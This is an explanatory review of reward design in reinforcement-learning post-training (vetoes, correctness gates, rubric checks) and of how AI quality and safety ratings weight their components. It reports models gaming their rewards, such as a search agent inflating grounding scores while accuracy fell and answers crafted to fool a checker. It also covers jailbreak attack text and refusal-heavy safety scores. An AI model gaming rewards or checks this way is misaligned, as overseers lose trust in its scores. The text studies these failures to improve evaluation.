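The veto clearly beat adding a reward for a clean result, but the size of that reward may explain part of the difference. Ban and colleagues gave it a weight of 1. If they also standardized it like the other rewards, and the detectors flagged 5 per cent of images, a flagged image would score 4.6 units below a clean one. That gap would outweigh most differences in preference, so a smaller weight might have worked better.

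The veto brought no overall improvement over training without detectors, but it changed which comparisons the model won. Clean text accounted for 9 per cent of its wins, up from 3 per cent, and faithfulness to the prompt for 16 per cent, up from 9 per cent. The model trained without detectors did better on composition and style. Averaging the two models' weights gave the best results, with win rates of 66.0 and 62.6 per cent under the Gemini judge.

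Ban and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of five checkpoints, which they chose using the Gemini judge on the same prompts. In live voting on the Arena leaderboard, people preferred both the model without detectors and the averaged model to the original. Ban and colleagues did not enter the vetoed model on its own, so the votes don't show whether people would notice its benefit.

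### Making other credit depend on the essentials

A rule can also guard against failures that the rubric already covers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, for example, uses a gate that cancels the reward when a response fails essential criteria. The grouped clinical criteria work similarly, but only within each group.

The gate can be severe when scores are continuous. Two partly met essential criteria are enough to trigger it, and a score of 0.95 counts as partly met if another answer in the group scored 1 on that criterion. In a task that requires copying text from an image, an answer with one wrong character in each of two essential passages could therefore lose its whole reward. The program rescales scores within each group to make small differences visible, but it does not raise scores to full credit when every answer in the group fails an essential criterion.

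A vision-language model with 30 billion parameters trained with this reward averaged 77.7 to 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. It averaged 76.4 to 77.4 when trained on automatically checked final answers alone, and 73.5 before either kind of training. The improvement reflects the whole method, including detailed rubrics and a specially trained checker, so it is only indirect evidence that the gate helps.

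*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account, shows what such a gate is meant to prevent. Verma trained a search agent with 4 billion parameters on a weighted sum of five components. The first was F1, here the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, which measured correctness. The second rewarded grounding, or use of the retrieved passages in the answer. The other three penalized too many tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

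Each component counted whether or not the answer was correct. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure to about 88 per cent, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen to 19.9 per cent, from 26.8 per cent at step 500. Training collapsed around step 1,302, with overlong, truncated outputs. Doubling the maximum length did not prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

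Verma then made the other components depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + g × (grounding reward − penalties), with g = F1 × σ(F1),

where σ is the logistic function. The gate g is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Suppose a completely wrong answer earns 0.6 for its behaviour, while an answer with an F1 of 0.5 earns nothing for its own. The plain sum prefers the wrong answer, 0.6 to 0.5. With the gate, the rewards are 0 and 0.5.

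The gate opens gradually, so a nearly right answer still gets some credit for good behaviour. But when an answer is wrong, the gate cancels penalties as well as rewards, so the answer earns 0 whether it follows one needless search or fifty. A fully correct answer could also score below a wrong one if its penalties exceeded its grounding reward by more than 1.37. Ban's veto avoids the first problem because it leaves negative preference rewards in place.

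Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. In a later comparison, training without the gate continued but gave worse results, while training on F1 alone collapsed. Among the changes to the reward's structure, replacing the adaptive gate with a fixed one gave the worst results. Several tests that removed a single component did not finish, one because it ran out of memory. The study is useful evidence of how an additive reward can fail, but weaker evidence for this particular gate.

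### Missed exploits, false alarms and ties

A veto covers only the failures that someone has thought to check for. Ban and colleagues designed their detectors after examining a model that had already learned the exploits. When they trained a second image generator, Ideogram-4, they saw no clear exploits and added no detectors. The same limit applies to the robot's safety filter, which cannot remove violations that its verifier does not predict.

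At each training step, *CARE* compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If a judge finds that the top answer satisfies a criterion only superficially, it rewrites the criterion or adds a veto. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast and the model returned a Python program, which passed because the criterion only required a script. The new check required a broadcast script.

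This method still reacts late. A new check affects a prompt only when that prompt comes up again, and one pass through the 9,000 training prompts takes about 94 steps. The trick can keep earning reward until then, and the new check does not carry over to other prompts.

The checks are also sometimes wrong. In *CARE*, human reviewers agreed with 99.1 per cent of the judge's decisions about exploits when the judge had the reference answer, but only 67.1 per cent when it did not. The table compares models trained on the original rubric with versions that added checks. It leaves out *CARE*'s separate procedure for sharpening criteria. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Arena-Hard tests open-ended answers, and the other two benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions.

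| Reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Added checks, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Added checks, with veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Veto, but no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

With reference answers, the veto beat averaging on all three tests, though by only 1.0 to 2.1 points. Without reference answers, the model did worse than with the original rubric on both instruction-following tests. *CARE* warns that a veto amplifies the effect of a wrongly specified check. If one of ten criteria wrongly fails a good answer, the answer loses a tenth of its reward under averaging and all of it under a hard veto.

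As with grouped criteria, errors accumulate as developers add checks. The trained checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* was right on 95.0 per cent of individual criteria. Each answer had about three criteria, and the checker judged all of them correctly for only 87.3 per cent of answers. Some of its errors gave undeserved credit and others withheld deserved credit.

An accurate check can also do harm when it is applied to the wrong prompts. For example, photographic realism is a fault in a storybook illustration but not when the user wants a photograph. Ban and colleagues therefore use a language model to decide in advance which detectors apply to each prompt. When they applied every veto to every prompt, the win rate under the Gemini judge fell from 63.5 to 55.9 per cent with their own preference model, but hardly changed with PickScore.

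A hard veto does not need to catch every exploit to discourage it. Let an honest answer earn u and an undetected exploit earn u + g. If the check catches an exploit with probability d and wrongly fails an honest answer with probability a, the exploit pays on average when

(1 − d)(u + g) > (1 − a)u.

With u = 0.5, g = 0.3 and no false alarms, catching 38 per cent of exploits is enough to make them receive less reward on average than honest answers. If the check wrongly fails 20 per cent of honest answers, it must catch more than half of exploits. But the catch rate d can fall during training, because the model is rewarded for the versions of an exploit that the check misses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, answers written to fool the checker received undeserved credit in 18.0 per cent of cases. Removing the program that checks extracted values against the correct ones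 raised that rate to 21.2 per cent.

Strict rules can also leave no basis for choosing among candidates. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of passing a hard gate, there is a 43 per cent chance that all eight answers in a group fail. Such a tie gives GRPO nothing to learn from, and in best-of-N the system would have to pick at random or decline to answer. Verma warns that a correctness gate can cause this problem on difficult tasks, where F1 is close to zero for almost every attempt. Verma recommends fine-tuning on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. Ban's narrower veto makes such ties less likely, because images that lose their preference reward can still differ in how faithfully they follow the prompt.

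## Published ratings of quality and safety

Published ratings compare finished models, and the people choosing among them often see only the combined score. OpenAI's HealthBench grades replies to 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes HealthBench's scoring rule and the company's own Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, counts unsafe answers in the 12 hazard categories that *AILuminate* lists, such as violent crimes, privacy and suicide. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University, averages five safety benchmarks.

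| Rating | Components | Weights, and who set them | Common scale | Minimum | Can a severe failure be averaged away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Criteria for each conversation | Positive or negative points in the physicians' rubrics; conversations count equally | Points earned divided by total positive points | None | Yes, within and across conversations |
| Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | Nine tests in four categories | 25% per category, 5 to 15% per test; Artificial Analysis | Percentages, with one rating converted to a 0–1 scale | None overall; some tests give a failed task zero | Yes, across tasks and tests |
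| AILuminate 1.0 | Unsafe answers in 12 hazard categories | Every answer counts equally in the overall rate; MLCommons | Rate of unsafe answers, compared with reference models | Under 0.1% unsafe for the top grade | Yes overall, but each hazard also has its own grade |
| HELM Safety | Five benchmarks | 20% each; Kaiyom and colleagues | 0 to 1 | None | Yes |

### Severe failures inside an average

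HealthBench subtracts points when a reply meets a negative criterion, but points earned on other criteria can offset the loss. Suppose a rubric about a feverish child gives 10 points for urgent referral, 7 for asking the child's age, 5 for warning signs and 3 for comfort measures, and subtracts 8 for recommending aspirin. A reply that earns the first three and recommends aspirin gets 14 of 25 points, or 56 per cent. A reply that gives only the referral and the comfort measures scores lower, at 52 per cent. HealthBench limits only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 100 per cent, so a single harmful reply can score below zero, but a drop from 100 to −100 per cent on one conversation lowers the average by only 0.04 percentage points.

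The Intelligence Index applies vetoes only to individual tasks. AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on office workflows, gives a task zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 68.5 per cent on that test and 53 on the index as a whole. The test counts for 5 per cent of the index, so breaking a guardrail on every task would have lowered GPT-6 Astra's index score by only 3.4 points.

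MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes AILuminate as giving each model an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, both based on the percentage of unsafe answers. The grades compare this percentage with the rate for reference models, which are the best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* "Very good" means less than half the reference rate, "good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times that rate, and "poor" means more than three times that rate.

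Suppose the reference rate is 1 per cent for every hazard, and a system gives unsafe answers to 4 per cent of the prompts about one hazard and to none of the others. If each hazard has the same number of prompts, the system's overall rate is 0.33 per cent. Its overall grade is then "very good" although its grade for that one hazard is "poor", so a buyer who looks only at the overall grade would miss the problem.

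In HELM Safety, three of the five benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests. A fourth, BBQ, tests for social bias. Only XSTest also penalizes refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. If a developer makes a model more cautious and raises the three refusal scores by 0.03 each, the average rises as long as XSTest falls by less than 0.09. Scale Labs avoids offsetting one kind of error against the other in its FORTRESS leaderboard by ranking models on harmful answers alone and showing the rate of needless refusals beside the rank. Readers can see which models are overcautious, but those models can still rank first.

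### How far weights can move a ranking

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the component scores of six models, so anyone can recompute the ranking. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt harmful requests, HarmBench covers a wider range of harmful behaviour, and AnthropicRedTeam uses conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers. The last two columns show averages with other weights. The first of these gives HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests 35 per cent each and the others 10 per cent each, as someone mainly worried about serious harm might.

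| Model | HarmBench | Simple-SafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic-RedTeam | XSTest | Equal weights | 35/35/10/10/10 | Without HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 | 0.965 | 0.983 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.862 | 0.980 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 | 0.866 | 0.968 |
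| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 | 0.796 | 0.965 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 | 0.749 | 0.948 |

With the new weights, Llama 4 Maverick overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order reverses when HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests each get more than about 30 per cent of the weight. But the two models are less than 0.01 apart under either set of weights, and the component scores are rounded to two decimals, so neither order is certain.

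Statisticians have a standard procedure for checking how much such choices matter. The handbook on composite indicators that the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008 describes two linked analyses. In an uncertainty analysis, the designer recomputes the ranking many times with other defensible choices of weights, scaling, combining rule and components. One summary of the results is the average shift in rank,

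R = (sum over candidates of |original rank − new rank|) / number of candidates.

In the example above, two of the six models move by one place, so R is 2/6, or 0.33. A sensitivity analysis then works out which choice causes the variation. If Y is the result, such as a model's rank, and X is one of the choices, such as the weights, the share of the variation due to X alone is

Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

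The numerator is the variance that remains when Y is averaged over all the other choices. If changing the weights barely affects the average result, this share is near zero.

The order of the models on HELM Safety is stable under the first kind of analysis. If every weight can vary between 10 and 40 per cent, only one of the 15 pairs, Gemini and Llama, can change places. If BBQ gets more weight and the other four benchmarks share the rest equally, GPT-5 stays ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 until BBQ has half the weight. GPT-5 can lose its lead at a lower BBQ weight if HarmBench, where it is furthest ahead, has little weight.

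The gaps between models are less stable than their order. Gemini trails GPT-5 by 0.068, but by only about 0.003 when HarmBench is excluded. HarmBench has by far the largest effective weight because its scores have a standard deviation of 0.21 across these models, compared with 0.03 or less for the other four benchmarks. A low HarmBench score therefore noticeably lowers the average, although Grok-4 still gets 0.84 overall with a HarmBench score of 0.40.

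Adding a harder version of a test can change the order more clearly. HELM Safety presents HarmBench's requests directly. Kaiyom and colleagues also tried them on nine models with attack text added to get past the models' safeguards, and scores fell by an average of 25.9 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 without the attack and 0.625 with it, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.849 and 0.765. If w is the weight on the attacked version, they tie when

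0.913 − 0.288w = 0.849 − 0.084w,

which gives w = 0.31. Claude 3 Haiku leads by 0.841 to 0.828 when attacks count for a quarter of the score, and GPT-4o mini leads by 0.807 to 0.769 when they count for half. Both are reasonable weights for a safety rating. Kaiyom and colleagues did not combine the two scores, so in effect the published average gives the attacked version a weight of zero.

### A new version of the same index

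Artificial Analysis changes the components of its Intelligence Index as well as their weights. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points on version 4.1.1, but the model scored 51 on version 4.3 in September. Claude Fable 5 fell from 60 on version 4.1 in June to 50 on version 4.3. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led version 4.3 with 53 points each, so a reader who compared their scores with the earlier 63 would wrongly conclude that the best models had become worse.

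About 40 per cent of the weight in version 4.3 went to tests that were not in version 4.1.1, including a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal. Changing the weights alone usually has a smaller effect than changing the tests. Raschka's gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4's category scores on version 5.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. These scores average 26.0 with equal weights and would average 28.1 with version 4.3's category weights (30, 20, 20 and 30 per cent).

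Removing easy questions from a test lowers a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. For version 5.0, Artificial Analysis cut CritPt, a physics test, from 70 problems to 40 by removing 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. A model that had solved 42 of the 70, including those 30, would drop from 60 to 30 per cent. CritPt has a weight of 10 per cent in the index, so the model's index score would fall by 3 points.

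The conversion to a common scale can also change a test's influence. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, which measures how often one model's work beats another's. Artificial Analysis converts it with

score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000,

limited to between 0 and 1. A lead of 200 Elo points adds 0.10 to this score and, at a weight of 15 per cent, 1.5 points to the index. If the divisor were 1,000, the same lead would add 3 points even though the stated weight had not changed.

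A rating that keeps the same tests avoids these breaks, but its scores can bunch near the top. Stanford AIMS's catalogue entries *HarmBench* and *SimpleSafetyTests* mark both benchmarks as saturated. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the HELM project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and Stanford no longer plans to add evaluations to its official leaderboards.

### Correcting for longer answers

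A long reply can meet more criteria than a short one without being more useful. HealthBench's length-adjusted score, the figure that OpenAI reports, therefore charges for length:

adjusted score = raw score − c × (characters − 2,000) / 500.

The length penalty c is 2.99 percentage points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a 2026 set of 525 conversations with clinicians. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

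The next table illustrates the effect of this correction on the training results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It applies both penalties to the models' average coverage and lists the results beside appropriateness, the reference measure. Coverage leaves out some of HealthBench's criteria, so the adjusted figures are not official HealthBench scores.

| Model | Characters | Coverage | Adjusted, c = 2.99 | Adjusted, c = 1.47 | Appropriateness |
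|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3,000 | 26.6 | 20.6 | 23.7 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 4,100 | 28.4 | 15.8 | 22.2 | 49.3 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | −11.6 | 12.1 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 6,800 | 30.4 | 1.7 | 16.3 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | −25.9 | 3.6 | 26.0 |

The untrained model ranks last on raw coverage but first on appropriateness. It also ranks first on coverage when either length penalty is applied, and the model trained on the weighted sum then ranks last. Training added 5.5 points of coverage and 8,700 characters. That is a gain of about 0.3 points per 500 characters, far less than either penalty deducts.

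The correction does not distinguish useful length from padding. It places the model trained to give shorter answers above ProRubric, although ProRubric did much better on the physician criteria. It also rewards very short replies. A one-line reply that meets no criteria, positive or negative, would score nearly 12 per cent with the larger length penalty.

AlpacaEval, an earlier benchmark, has a judge compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Its length-controlled version fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then calculates how often the model would win if the length difference were zero. The size of this correction depends on how strongly length correlated with the judge's preferences in the data, whereas HealthBench subtracts the same amount per character for every model.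 AlpacaEval's method suits comparing pairs of answers, while HealthBench's can be applied to a single reply and is easy to check by hand. However, HealthBench's method also lets developers calculate exactly how much cutting a sentence would reduce the penalty.

### When general ability raises a safety score

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. They use the term for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. Their method has three steps:

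1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and reading tests, and standardize each benchmark.
2. Find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most across the models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance and serves as the capability score.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

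Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so Ren and colleagues regard a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability as hardly distinct from it. They call a correlation below 0.40 low.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
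| BBQ, questions whose answer is in the text | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval, discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with automated attack text | −0.28 |
| BBQ, questions whose answer is not in the text | −0.37 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks examined correlated closely with capability. With only 26 models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily arise by chance, so the three middle rows show no clear relation.

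The two BBQ rows matter for HELM Safety, which uses accuracy as its main BBQ score. When the text does not reveal who committed a crime, the right answer is "I don't know", and a biased model may name someone anyway. When the text does reveal it, the question largely tests reading comprehension. BBQ includes these questions only as a comparison, and Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on them as a safety measure.

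The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is another sum in which one component has most of the effective weight. It adds a calibration error to a second term that becomes small when the model is highly accurate. Differences between models come mostly from the second term, and Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96. When they used the calibration error alone, the correlation was only 0.20.

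When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a higher score is weak evidence that the developer's safety work caused the improvement. The benchmark may still measure safety, since a model that makes fewer factual mistakes may be safer for some uses. The correlations also depend on the models in the sample, which ranged from 0.5 billion parameters to some of the largest open models of 2024. Such a wide range tends to raise correlations, so they may be weaker among leading models of similar ability. The last row of the table shows that greater capability does not always mean greater safety, since the more capable models knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

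### Evidence that developers game the ratings

The rank reversals above are evidence that the ranking is sensitive to the weights. The order changed without any model changing its behaviour or any developer having to act. Evidence of gaming would require a reference measure.

The organizations that publish the ratings take precautions against gaming. In version 4.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers "to prevent gaming", and version 4.3 raised that weight from 40 to 45 per cent. One of the coding tests in version 5.0 gives zero to any attempt in which the agent looked up the solution. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes practice prompts that developers can use to improve their systems and hidden prompts that help prevent overfitting. These precautions show that the organizations consider gaming plausible, but they are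 not evidence that any developer has done it.

The strongest evidence comes from the clinical training runs, which showed that a model can game a HealthBench-style weighted sum, though the researchers designed those runs to study this problem. In machine translation, some teams trained on the metrics that later ranked them, but the effect on their rankings is uncertain.

MLCommons' two sets of prompts, practice and hidden, allow a more direct test of overfitting. A system that gives unsafe answers much more often on the hidden prompts than on the practice prompts may have overfitted to the practice prompts, or the hidden prompts may be harder. Overfitting is the more likely explanation if other systems show no such gap.
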